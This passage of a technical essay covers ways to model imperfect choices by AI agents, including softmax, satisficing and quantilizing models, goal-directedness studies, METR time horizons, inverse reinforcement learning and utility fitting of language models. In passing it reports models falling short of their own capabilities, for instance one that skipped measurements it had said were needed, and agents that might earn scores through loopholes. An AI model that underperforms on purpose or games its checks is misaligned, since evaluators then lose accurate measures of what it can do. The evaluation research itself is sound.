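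The stakes column assumes that lambda, epsilon and the aspiration level are fixed numbers of points, which may not be true of an agent. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 60% of the maximum would average 77.5 at the higher stakes, and so would a softmax agent whose noise grew in proportion to the payoffs, which is roughly how people behaved in Laury and Holt's experiments. A score near 77.5 would then be little help in telling which model is right. The quantilizer's 6.0 also assumes that the base distribution gives the new options some probability. If it gave them none, the score would stay at 7.75.

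### Tests an evaluator can run

An evaluator can use these differences as tests by fitting each model to the original menu, writing down its predictions for a changed menu, and only then running the agent on the changed menu. Multiplying every payoff is a weak test for an AI agent, since the agent may treat it as a change of units. Raising a single payoff avoids this problem. If the best option goes from 10 to 20, its softmax weight becomes 1,339 out of 1,405, so the softmax agent should pick it 95% of the time, while the satisficer and the quantilizer should still pick it 25% of the time.

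| Change to the task | Softmax | Satisficer | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option raised from 10 to 20: how often the agent picks it | 95% | 25% | 25% |
| Minimum target raised from 6 to 9: average payoff | 7.76 | 9.5 | 7.75 |
| Ten worthless options added: average payoff | 7.07 | 7.75 | 6.0 |
| Five attempts: chance that at least one finds the 10 | 89% | 76% | 76% |

Epsilon-optimality only sets bounds on an agent's performance. In the first test, an average loss of at most 2.25 means the agent picks the best option at least 80% of the time, which would rule out both the satisficer and the quantilizer.

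Twenty runs are plenty to tell 95% from 25%. The third test needs more, because after 100 runs the average still has a standard error of about 0.2 or 0.3 points. The individual choices help distinguish the two agents, because the softmax agent should take a worthless option about 10% of the time and the satisficer should never take one.

The test with five attempts mainly separates random errors from systematic ones. Its predictions depend on the attempts being independent and on the satisficer searching in a new random order each time. A satisficer that reads the same list from the top picks the same option in all five attempts, so extra attempts don't help. An agent that picks the best option unless it runs out of tokens, which happens at random in 9 of 40 runs, would almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts.

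### Raising a satisficer's target

A satisficer's score reflects its aspiration level as well as its ability. The agent that accepts any option worth at least 6 averages 7.75, but it would find the option worth 10 every time if its aspiration level were 10. Its score therefore understates what it can do by 2.25 points. Running the same test more often would estimate the 7.75 average more precisely but would not reduce that gap.

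The remedy is to raise the target until the score stops rising. Suppose the agent has enough tokens to inspect only five options and must then take the best one it has seen. With a target of 10, it finds the option worth 10 half the time and averages 8.81. Raising the target further cannot improve this average, so 8.81 is the agent's ability at that budget.

A new target can raise an agent's score even if the agent was not satisficing, because the target can also change what the agent values. If the softmax agent treated every option below 9 as worthless, its average would rise from 7.76 to 8.94 with the same lambda. A satisficer with a higher target should open more options before it stops, so checking the log can help distinguish the two explanations.

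### Ability and effort

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a softmax-based measure of goal-directedness, meaning how strongly an agent pursues its goal. They find the lambda that best predicts the agent's choices, then calculate how much higher the average log probability of those choices is under softmax with that lambda than under random choice.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best softmax model also predicts 80%, for an average log probability of −0.50. Random choice gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. Doubling the value of the cheese changes neither score, because the best-fitting lambda halves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese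 also scores 0.69, though they note that one could give such behaviour a negative sign.

On the ten-option menu, the softmax agent, the satisficer and the quantilizer all score 0.47 out of a maximum of 2.30. Under softmax, an option's log probability is lambda × utility minus a constant, so the average log probability depends only on the agent's average utility, which is the same for all three. For repeated choices from one menu, the measure is therefore another way of expressing average utility. A low score could mean either that the agent lacks ability or that it isn't trying.

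Tom Everitt, who worked on that paper, later led an attempt to separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a language model achieves with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance at full capability − random performance)

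Random choice earns 5 on average on the ten-option menu. A satisficer that averages 7.75 but could have found the option worth 10 every time has a goal-directedness of (7.75 − 5) ÷ (10 − 5) = 0.55. A softmax agent with the same average scores 1 if the noise in its judgement is a real limit on its ability.

Performance at full capability is the hard part to measure. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by testing each part of a task separately. Their models stacked simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and could measure a block as often as they liked. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In a separate test, it only had to report the height of one block. The researchers then simulated a model that measured equally well in both:

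1. Take the true block heights from a run of the tower task.
2. Add to each height an error drawn from the model's own errors in the separate measuring test.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and record the sum of their true heights.

The average over 10,000 simulations is the performance at full capability. Two blocks picked at random give the baseline.

In another task, the model was given the block heights and had to plan two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it had to build those towers while 20% of its actions were replaced by random ones and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined measuring, planning and building. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted every task and subtask 30 times each with three, four and five blocks.

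Most models fell short of their own capabilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, so they were certainly too high. Four measurements per block would have halved the typical error.

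Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Both built imperfect towers in the task with random disruptions, but did about as well as their results on the separate parts predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower when that was the only task, but did no better than the others on the whole task, so their goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below what its measuring ability allowed.

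These results support comparing an agent's skill at a step on its own with its skill at the same step inside a longer task. If a model also makes little effort on the short test, this comparison underestimates its capability and overestimates its goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues also dropped runs that had not finished after about 100 steps, which removes some failures. A model trained to keep its answers short may be trading accuracy for brevity, as a satisficer does when each inspection uses resources. The models date from before April 2025, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies, so the rankings are weak evidence about current agents.

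A follow-up, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), starts with standard capability tests because, again, an agent that always fails may be unable to succeed. It then changes the environment without changing the difficulty. The agent coped well with these changes, but irrelevant cues that resembled a goal affected its behaviour. An evaluator could add such cues to the menu, for example by labelling a poor option "target". A drop in the score would suggest distraction, since the payoffs and the number of options would be unchanged.

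### Rating chess players by their moves

In chess, an evaluator can estimate ability from individual choices because a strong program can put a value on every legal move. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth used these values to rate players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. They fitted their formulas to large sets of tournament games by players with a wide range of Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength.

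Their players have two parameters where softmax has one. Sensitivity, s, is how well a player perceives small differences in value, and lower is better. Consistency, c, is how well the player avoids mistakes, and higher is better. Both enter through the term

exp(−(value lost ÷ s)^c)

If these terms were used directly as weights and c were 1, this would be softmax with a lambda of 1/s. The table shows what a higher c would do on the ten-option menu, with s at 2.78 to match a lambda of 0.36:

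| Points lost | Likelihood relative to the best option, c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 88% |
| 4 | 24% | 13% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 0.0002% |

The player with a c of 2 makes more small errors but almost no blunders. A single lambda cannot describe that combination, which matters to an evaluator who can tolerate small losses but not large ones. The blog post *depth of satisficing* (2015) argues that the approach applies well beyond chess as a general way of "converting utilities into probabilities".

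Applying it elsewhere requires a judge better than the agent. According to the slides for *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, a lead of 200 to 400 Elo points is enough. A player with a 200-point lead is expected to score about 76% in a match. Few tasks outside games have a judge that much better than the best current agents. The slides also include the caveat that people plan several moves ahead, which conflicts with treating each move as a separate choice.

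### Choosing well and executing well

An agent can also choose the right action and then carry it out badly. *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains* (Archibald and Nieves-Rivera, 2024) studies this problem using darts, in which a player chooses where to aim and then throws with some error. An observer sees where each dart lands but not where the player aimed. The paper describes decision-making skill by the lambda of a softmax choice among targets, and execution skill by the standard deviation of the throw.

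The two skills interact because the best target depends on the player's accuracy. Suppose one target scores 10 for a hit and nothing for a miss, while another scores 6 either way. A player who hits the first target 80% of the time should aim at it, for an average of 8. A player who hits it 50% of the time would average only 5 and should choose the second. An evaluator who ignored execution error would wrongly count that choice as a failure of judgement.

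One simple method compares a player's average score with the scores that perfect decision-makers of different accuracy would get. It fails when the player chooses badly, because it attributes every lost point to poor throwing. The joint method of Archibald and Nieves-Rivera instead calculates, for each combination of lambda and accuracy,

probability of landing at x = sum over all targets t of (softmax probability of aiming at t) × (probability of landing at x when aiming at t)

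The method updates the probability of each combination of execution skill and decision-making skill after every dart throw. A tight cluster of darts around a poor target indicates good execution and bad judgement, while darts scattered around a good target indicate the reverse. In experiments, estimating both skills together made the estimates of execution skill more accurate and more robust to differences in how agents made decisions.

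Their method assumes that skill stays constant. A later paper, *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (Nieves-Rivera and Archibald, 2024), lets skill change over time, for instance as a baseball pitcher tires. An evaluator might want to do the same for an AI agent whose work gets worse during a long task.

If the evaluator knows the intended action, none of this inference is necessary, because the execution error is the difference between the intended and the actual result. AI agents often write down a plan before they act. An evaluator can check whether the plan was good and whether the agent followed it, as long as the agent was really trying to carry out that plan. The evaluator can also supply the plan, as Everitt and colleagues did when they asked models to build a specified tower.

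### Success curves and time horizons

Many agent evaluations record only whether a run passed, so the pass mark affects which agent looks most capable. On the original menu, with a pass mark of 6, the satisficer and the quantilizer pass 100% of the time and the softmax agent passes 78% of the time. With a pass mark of 9, the softmax agent passes 61% of the time and the other two pass 50% of the time. The agent that sometimes runs out of tokens passes 77.5% of the time with either pass mark.

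The best-known measure based on pass rates is the time horizon, from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the original version as

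log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = alpha − beta × log2(t)

where p is the probability of success and t is the human time. Solving for p gives

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(alpha − beta × log2(t))))

This is the softmax formula for two options, with alpha − beta × log2(t) in place of lambda × the difference in utility. The horizon is the task length t at which alpha − beta × log2(t) is zero. Suppose an agent's horizon is one hour and beta is 0.69, so that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The agent succeeds on 67% of half-hour tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, and its 99% horizon is 36 seconds.

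The resemblance is only mathematical. Softmax describes an agent choosing between options it values differently, but an agent does not choose between success and failure. Beta measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer, so it does not measure rationality or predict what would happen at higher stakes. The curve treats all failures alike, whether the agent chose a bad approach, made a typing error or submitted its work too soon.

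An agent with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, six attempts raise the share of tasks solved at least once from 50% to 66%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, the share would rise to 98%. Six runs cannot establish that an agent always succeeds on a task, since an agent with an 80% success rate would pass all six 26% of the time. But the pattern suggests that many failures were systematic, and noise that is independent across attempts would not explain those.

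Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, relating difficulty to human time with a flexible curve instead of a straight line, and the curve predicted held-out results better. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

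The human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Trends in capability are thus better supported than the exact horizon of any one agent.

In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were rapidly improving at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

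METR checks whether an agent had enough tokens and whether it got its score through a loophole. An agent that stops at the first solution that looks good enough could pass both checks and still fail tasks within its ability. To find out how often this happens, an evaluator could compare two reruns of the failed tasks, one with the original instructions and one with a stricter target, such as requiring the agent to test its solution on unusual inputs before submitting.

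## What each model implies about an agent's preferences

Preference inference means estimating an agent's utilities from its choices. When each action also affects what the agent can do next, machine-learning researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning. The analyst assumes a behavioural model, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and looks for a reward function that would produce the observed policy. If the agent chooses in some other way, the model is misspecified, and the analyst may infer preferences that the agent does not have.

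### Strong preferences and noisy choices

For any two options i and j, the softmax formula implies

log(probability of i ÷ probability of j) = lambda × (utility of i − utility of j)

Choices reveal only the product of lambda and the gap in value between two options. On the ten-option menu, a lambda of 0.36 and a gap of 1 point between the two best options imply the same odds as a lambda of 0.036 and a gap of 10 points. However many choices the analyst records, they can't distinguish an agent with strong preferences and a lot of noise from one with weak preferences and little noise. They still reveal the relative sizes of the gaps. Under any lambda, the gap between the 9 and the 6 is three times the gap between the 10 and the 9.

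One way around this is to fix the scale by convention. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) describes an agent by its weights on money, equality and the environment, and requires the sizes of the weights to add up to 1. The weights then show the agent's relative priorities, but not how much it cares about the outcome overall.

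Another way is to include something whose utility the analyst already knows. In a University of Alberta master's thesis, *Estimating the Preferences of Imperfectly Rational Agents*, Chui (2023) treats each payoff as some units of a good plus a sum of money. Suppose an extra dollar multiplies an option's odds of being chosen by 1.43, and an extra unit of the good multiplies them by 6.05. The natural logarithms are 0.36 and 1.8, so a unit is worth 1.8 ÷ 0.36 = 5 dollars, and lambda is 0.36 per dollar. When Chui removed the money, the estimates were wrong by up to a factor of ten. With an AI agent, points in the task could replace the money, but only if the agent values the points as stated.

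### What a softmax analyst gets right

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. Let R be the agent's true reward function, g the process that turns it into behaviour, and f the analyst's model of that process. With unlimited data, the analyst settles on some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). Write π(a | s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and Q*(s, a) for the expected reward from taking a and then acting optimally. The theorems say:

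- **Optimal behaviour.** An analyst who assumes softmax always recovers the right optimal policies if and only if, in every situation, π(a | s) > 0 for all actions and the most probable actions are exactly the optimal ones: argmax π(a | s) = argmax Q*(s, a).
- **The full ranking of policies.** The same analyst also ranks every policy correctly, including the bad ones, if and only if π(a | s) is proportional to exp(lambda × Q*(s, a)) for some positive lambda. The analyst may have the wrong lambda, but nothing else may be wrong.
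- **Assuming optimality.** An analyst who assumes that the agent always acts optimally is robust to no error at all. Even if the assumption is true, the choices do not reveal the full ranking.

For a single menu, softmax can reproduce any set of positive probabilities if option i has a utility of log(probability of i) ÷ lambda. An analyst who fits softmax will therefore always conclude that the most frequently chosen option is the best, which is correct whenever the agent does choose the best option most often.

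The ranking of policies is harder to recover because it includes random mixtures of options. Suppose an agent chooses among options worth 10, 5 and 2 with probabilities proportional to their worth. An analyst who assumes softmax with lambda set to 1 infers utilities of log 10 = 2.30, log 5 = 1.61 and log 2 = 0.69, up to a constant. These utilities rank the three options correctly but can misrank mixtures of them. A coin toss between the best and worst options is worth 6 on average, more than the middle option's 5, but the inferred utilities give the coin toss 1.50 and the middle option 1.61. The inferred utilities rank every such mixture correctly only if they equal the true ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, and this happens only if the agent uses softmax.

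The optimality assumption fails because it implies that every action the agent takes is optimal. An analyst who makes this assumption and eventually sees the softmax agent pick all ten options must conclude that all ten are equally good.

### The ten-option menu

An epsilon-optimal agent is guaranteed to meet the condition for recovering optimal behaviour only if epsilon is small enough. With epsilon at 2.25, the agent could always take the option worth 9, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that this option was the best. If epsilon is below 0.5, the agent must choose the option worth 10 more than half the time, since every other choice loses at least 1 point, and the analyst correctly identifies it as the best.

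The satisficing agent with an aspiration level of 6 fails the condition. If it searches in random order, it chooses the options worth 10, 9, 6 and 6 equally often, so an analyst who assumes softmax choice infers that all four are equally good. An assistant that acted on these inferred preferences would deliver a 6 as readily as a 10.

The quantilizer with a uniform base distribution and q = 0.4 leads to the same conclusion as the random-order satisficer. The error is worse when the best option is obscure and has a base probability of 1%, while each of the others has 11%. The quantilizer then takes the 10 only 2.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the 9, 27.5% for each 6, and 7.5% for each 5.

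These agents also never choose some options, which strictly breaks the requirement that every probability be positive. Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms would treat such options as merely rare. The table therefore gives them a probability of 0.1%. It shows the utilities that an analyst with a lambda of 0.36 would infer, on a scale where the best option is always 10:

| True worth | Satisficer, random order | Quantilizer, obscure best option | Agent that scores zero when it runs out of tokens |
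|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 16.7 | −8.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 16.7 | −8.5 |
| 5 | −5.3 | 13.1 | −8.5 |
| 4, 3 or 2 | −5.3 | 1.1 | −8.5 |
| 0 | −5.3 | 1.1 | 6.6 |

For the satisficer, the analyst infers a 15-point gap between options scored 6 and 5, which differ by only 1 point. For the quantilizer, the best option appears worse than one scored 5. For the agent that runs out of tokens in 9 of 40 runs, the analyst correctly identifies the favourite option but concludes that the agent's second choice is to get nothing.

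Using the right model corrects some of this. An analyst who knows the quantilizer's base distribution can divide each choice frequency by the base probability. The result is 2.5 for the 10, the 9 and the 6s, and 0.7 for the 5s. The analyst still can't rank the top four, because the agent's choices don't depend on the differences between them. A satisficer's choices likewise show only which options reach its aspiration level.

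Varying the aspiration level reveals more about the agent's preferences. If an evaluator sets targets of 6, 9 and 10 equally often, the random-order satisficer picks the option worth 10 58% of the time, the option worth 9 25% of the time, and each option worth 6 8% of the time. Even an analyst who assumes softmax choice would then rank these options correctly.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

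*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls a reward function partially identifiable when several reward functions would produce the same policy under the assumed model. This problem remains even if the model is correct and the data are unlimited.

Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. An agent that values X at 10 and Y at 0 expects 5 from the action, and so does an agent that values both at 5, so the two behave identically. Under softmax with a known lambda, all the remaining ambiguity about preferences is of this kind, and it does not affect predictions as long as the environment stays the same. But if the probability of X rises to 90%, the action becomes worth 9 to the first agent and is still worth 5 to the second. Preferences inferred in one environment may therefore give the wrong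 predictions in another, even if the analyst made no error.

Skalse and Abate note earlier work showing that observations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. In the example, observing the agents at two different probabilities of X would be enough to tell them apart. This is practical with AI agents because an evaluator can change a simulated environment and run the same agent again.

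### How large the errors get

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct model of the environment need not yield nearly correct preferences. Skalse and Abate had supposed in 2023 that it would, in work that counted an inferred reward function as either right or wrong. The 2024 paper measures error on a scale from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways.

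The discount factor is the weight an agent gives to a reward that comes one step later. For the optimality and softmax models, any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can lead to an error of about 0.5 in the inferred rewards. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.90 might have a reward function that gives it 0.90 × B for entering a certain room and takes away B when it leaves one step later. The agent discounts the loss to 0.90 × B, so the two cancel and its behaviour is the same whatever B is. An agent with a discount factor of 0.89 would gain 0.01 × B from each visit. If B were 1,000, that would be 10 points, which could easily outweigh all its other rewards.

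The first agent's behaviour is therefore consistent with reward functions that would make the second agent behave in completely different ways. If two of these reward functions are at opposite ends of the scale, any reward function the analyst infers must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

The same holds for errors about the outcomes of actions. For example, an evaluator might assume that an agent knows a tool fails 10% of the time when the agent expects 11%. By contrast, an error in lambda alone causes no error on this scale.

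Another theorem is that no continuous behavioural model, including softmax, is robust to small errors in the observed policy. If two options differ by 0.01 points and lambda is 0.36, a softmax agent picks the better one 50.09% of the time. If the recorded rate is 49.91%, the analyst infers the opposite preference, and the error jumps from 0 to 1. The error is this large even though very little is at stake, because the scale doesn't measure how strong a preference is.

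These are all worst cases that arise only if the true reward function could be almost anything, so ruling out some reward functions can remove them. For example, if the agent gets a reward from only one kind of event, an error about the discount factor no longer changes which policies are optimal. But the analyst then needs good reasons for ruling out the other reward functions.

### Simulated agents with known biases

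Before these theorems, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulations in *Human irrationality* to measure the damage from wrong models. They altered the standard equation for calculating optimal plans to produce eight types of biased agent. Some looked only a few steps ahead, for example, while others overestimated the chance of good outcomes or their control over random events. In one set of tests, the agents moved through 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions. The true reward function was one of 64 possibilities, and the analyst calculated the probability of each from up to 30 observed steps.

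When the analyst knew the agent's exact bias, seven of the eight types of biased agent could reveal more about the reward function than a perfectly rational agent did. A rational agent may do the same thing under many different reward functions, while a biased agent's behaviour varies more between them. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, cars that planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four, so the analyst typically gave the true one a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. When the cars planned only three steps ahead, that probability rose to 50%.

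When the analyst instead assumed softmax with a lambda of 10, the results were much worse. Assuming the wrong model affected the results far more than the differences between the biases did, and in some cases the analyst would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted agent on a grid went to a small reward nearby because the larger one was too far ahead for it to consider. The analyst, assuming softmax, concluded that the agent valued the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

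A model of the right type often outperformed softmax even when its parameter was wrong. This suggests that evaluators should decide whether an agent is short-sighted or noisy before carefully estimating how short-sighted or noisy it is. However, most of the environments were tiny, and each simulated agent had only one bias.

### Known values in laboratory games

Chui's thesis tested preference inference on real people whose payoffs the researcher knew. Workers recruited online each played 24 two-player games with three actions per player, and saw only the total payoffs. Afterwards, Chui chose a hidden value for one unit of an imaginary good and split each payoff into units of the good and a payment. For example, if the hidden value was 5, a payoff of 60 could become 8 units and a payment of 20. Chui then used each model to infer the hidden value from the players' choices.

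Chui repeated this 25 times for each of five values. These are the average errors, as a percentage of the true value:

| True value of a unit | Nash equilibrium | QRE | QRE plus random players | Quantal cognitive hierarchy, random level 0 | Quantal cognitive hierarchy, rule-based level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,041% | 14% | 827% | 193% | 6% |
| 10 | 288% | 11% | 204% | 32% | 6% |
| 20 | 64% | 11% | 37% | 12% | 5% |
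| 40 | 29% | 13% | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| 80 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 5% |

Nash equilibrium did worst, with an estimate for the lowest value that was wrong by a factor of about ten. QRE was much better, but its errors were still about twice those of the best model. In that model, level-0 players follow simple rules adapted from Wright and Leyton-Brown's, with softmax noise. These rules depend on the payoffs, so even level-0 players' choices provide information about what they value. Completely random players' choices provide no such information, and when Chui added these players to QRE, the estimates for low values became far worse, so a more flexible model of error is not always safer.

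QRE with rule-based players had errors of 6% to 8%, nearly as low as the best model's. A model in which everyone followed the rules and nobody reasoned about the other player had errors of 11% to 14%, about the same as plain QRE. An earlier report on the project, *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (Chui and Hartline, 2022), also stresses the importance of modelling non-strategic play as something other than uniform noise.

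The test is cleaner than most real cases because the players never saw the good and could not misjudge its value. The result may also apply only to people who play each game once. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) inferred preferences from repeated games and compared four behavioural equilibrium models with a method based on regret. The regret method found the exact value less often, but did not make large errors. An evaluator might prefer such a method if a badly wrong estimate of an agent's preferences would cause serious problems.

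### Simplicity and the sign of a preference

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an analyst cannot learn an agent's biases and preferences together by looking for the simplest explanation of its behaviour. Every explanation has to reproduce the agent's policy, so none can be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. An explanation in which the agent has no preferences needs little more than that description, so it is always among the simplest, and the analyst has almost no reason to reject it on grounds of simplicity.

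In the softmax model, replacing every utility with its negative and lambda with −lambda leaves lambda × utility unchanged, so the predicted choices are the same. An agent that tends to choose the options it likes most is therefore indistinguishable from one with the opposite preferences that tends to choose the options it likes least. Analysts avoid this ambiguity by assuming that lambda is positive, but they can't confirm that assumption from the agent's choices.

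Analysts do not have to rely on simplicity alone. They can assume softmax with a positive lambda, which rules out both the agent that wants nothing and the agent that wants the opposite. That model may be misspecified and lead to the errors described above, but analysts can compare it with other models on new data.

Another reply is to learn the biases separately from the preferences, since the theorem concerns an analyst who learns both at once from a single stream of data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning them in two steps in 2019, but Skalse and Abate report that they found significant practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues add that the benefit over assuming softmax was very limited. Shah's team attributed this to their neural network being less reliable than exact planning.

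AI evaluations suit this approach because an evaluator can give an agent thousands of tasks with stated payoffs, learn what errors it makes, and then apply that error model to tasks where its preferences are unknown. For this to work, the agent must want the stated payoffs in the first set of tasks and make the same kinds of error in the second. Neither condition is certain, but both are easier to defend than a general belief that the simplest explanation is true.

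### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

The best-known attempt to infer language models' preferences on a large scale is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked most questions ten times at a temperature of 1 and presented each pair in both orders.

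Their noise model is Thurstonian, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome x has a utility that varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw, so

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. Unlike softmax, this allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. It has the same problem of scale, however. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model picks the better outcome 76% of the time. Multiplying everything by ten changes nothing.

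The fitted utilities predicted new choices better for larger models. The largest models had preference cycles in under 1% of sampled triples. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time and something else in the rest. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. But these results, like a high score on Afriat's index, show only that some utility function summarizes the choices well, not that the model pursues it.

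The most striking result was that GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. To calculate such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

utility of N lives = a × log(N) + b

If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is exp((difference in *b*) ÷ *a*). If *b* differs by 1.15 and *a* is 0.5, the rate is about 10 to 1. If *a* were 0.25 because the model's choices depended less on the number of lives, the same difference in *b* would imply a rate of about 100 to 1. An extreme exchange rate may reflect weak sensitivity to numbers as much as a strong preference between countries. Reporting *a* alongside the rate would help to separate the two.

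Mazeika and colleagues also assume that a model is expressing indifference if it answers "A" whichever option comes first. They average its answers over the two orders, which gives each option 50%. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. They found that averaging made the fitted utilities predict new choices much better.

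A fixed bias towards "A" would explain the same answers, since a large enough difference in value would outweigh it, but it has different implications for the model's preferences. Suppose a model would pick the car 73% of the time without any bias, and the bias adds 4 to the log odds of whichever option comes first. The model then picks the car 99% of the time when the car is first and 5% of the time when it is second. The average is 52%, which looks like indifference even though the model clearly prefers the car. A softmax fit with a separate term for position would recover the 73%.

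Buchanan and Foster checked their method against known preferences for a narrower kind of choice, one-token choices between portfolios. They trained an open model to two specified levels of risk aversion and recovered both with high precision from menus that the model had not seen in training. This supports fitting utilities to such choices, but they leave open whether a model that reasons at length before choosing has the same preferences.

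### From stated preferences to behaviour

Later work has questioned whether one utility function is enough to describe a model's preferences. Chawla and colleagues found mixtures of rankings in open-weight models. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' judgements of what a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $12 for one item and $5 for another, they should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $7. The models' answers departed from such rules too much for any single utility function to summarize them faithfully. The models were judging someone else's preferences, however, so their own could be more consistent.

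Forcing a choice between "A" and "B" is also open to criticism, because evaluators have to guess whether a 50% split means indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) avoided this by letting models answer that two actions were equal or that the choice depended on the circumstances. It left those answers out of the rankings and reported their frequency separately.

A more serious concern is that fitted utilities may not predict what a model does when it is not answering questions about its preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) asked whether language models' stated and revealed preferences agree. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities that predicted more than 85% of new pairwise choices in every case. The models then competed at tasks where the winning entry would lead a sponsor to fund some outcome. If the fitted utilities acted as incentives, the models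 should have produced better work for outcomes they ranked highly. The paper instead describes a gap between utility and behaviour.

Abels and colleagues examined the same question with a model that estimates preferences and errors together. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games about public goods, shared risks and a shared resource. They estimated the preference weights, lambda, the discount factor, how often the agent looked only one step ahead, its tendency to repeat its last action, and how often it chose completely at random. A low contribution in these games may reflect indifference to the partner, short planning or heavy discounting, just as a low tau may reflect a preference for cooperating. The full model predicted new scenarios better than simpler versions did, and better than a model that assumed optimal planning.

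The three models also took 15 tests of social and environmental preferences, ten of them established and five designed for the study. On those tests, all three valued the partner's payoff about as much as their own, but in the games they put almost no weight on it. Poor planning cannot explain this difference, because even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted.

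The AI models mostly followed instructions to have particular priorities, but more closely in some games than in others. When they were told to care only about the environment, a target weight of 1, their average environmental weight was 0.99 in the shared-risk game and 0.42 in the shared-resource game. They may have followed the instruction less closely in the resource game, or the fitted model may have misestimated their preferences there. Its prior gives more weight to near-optimal behaviour, so an odd choice that could be either an error or a preference is more likely to be counted as a preference. Refitting with weaker assumptions about optimality would show how much of the 0.42 depends on them.

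## What each model predicts when agents interact

When agents interact, each agent's mistakes change what is best for the others. These effects can cancel out or compound, so two models of error that make similar predictions about an agent acting alone can predict very different outcomes in a game.

### The Traveler's Dilemma

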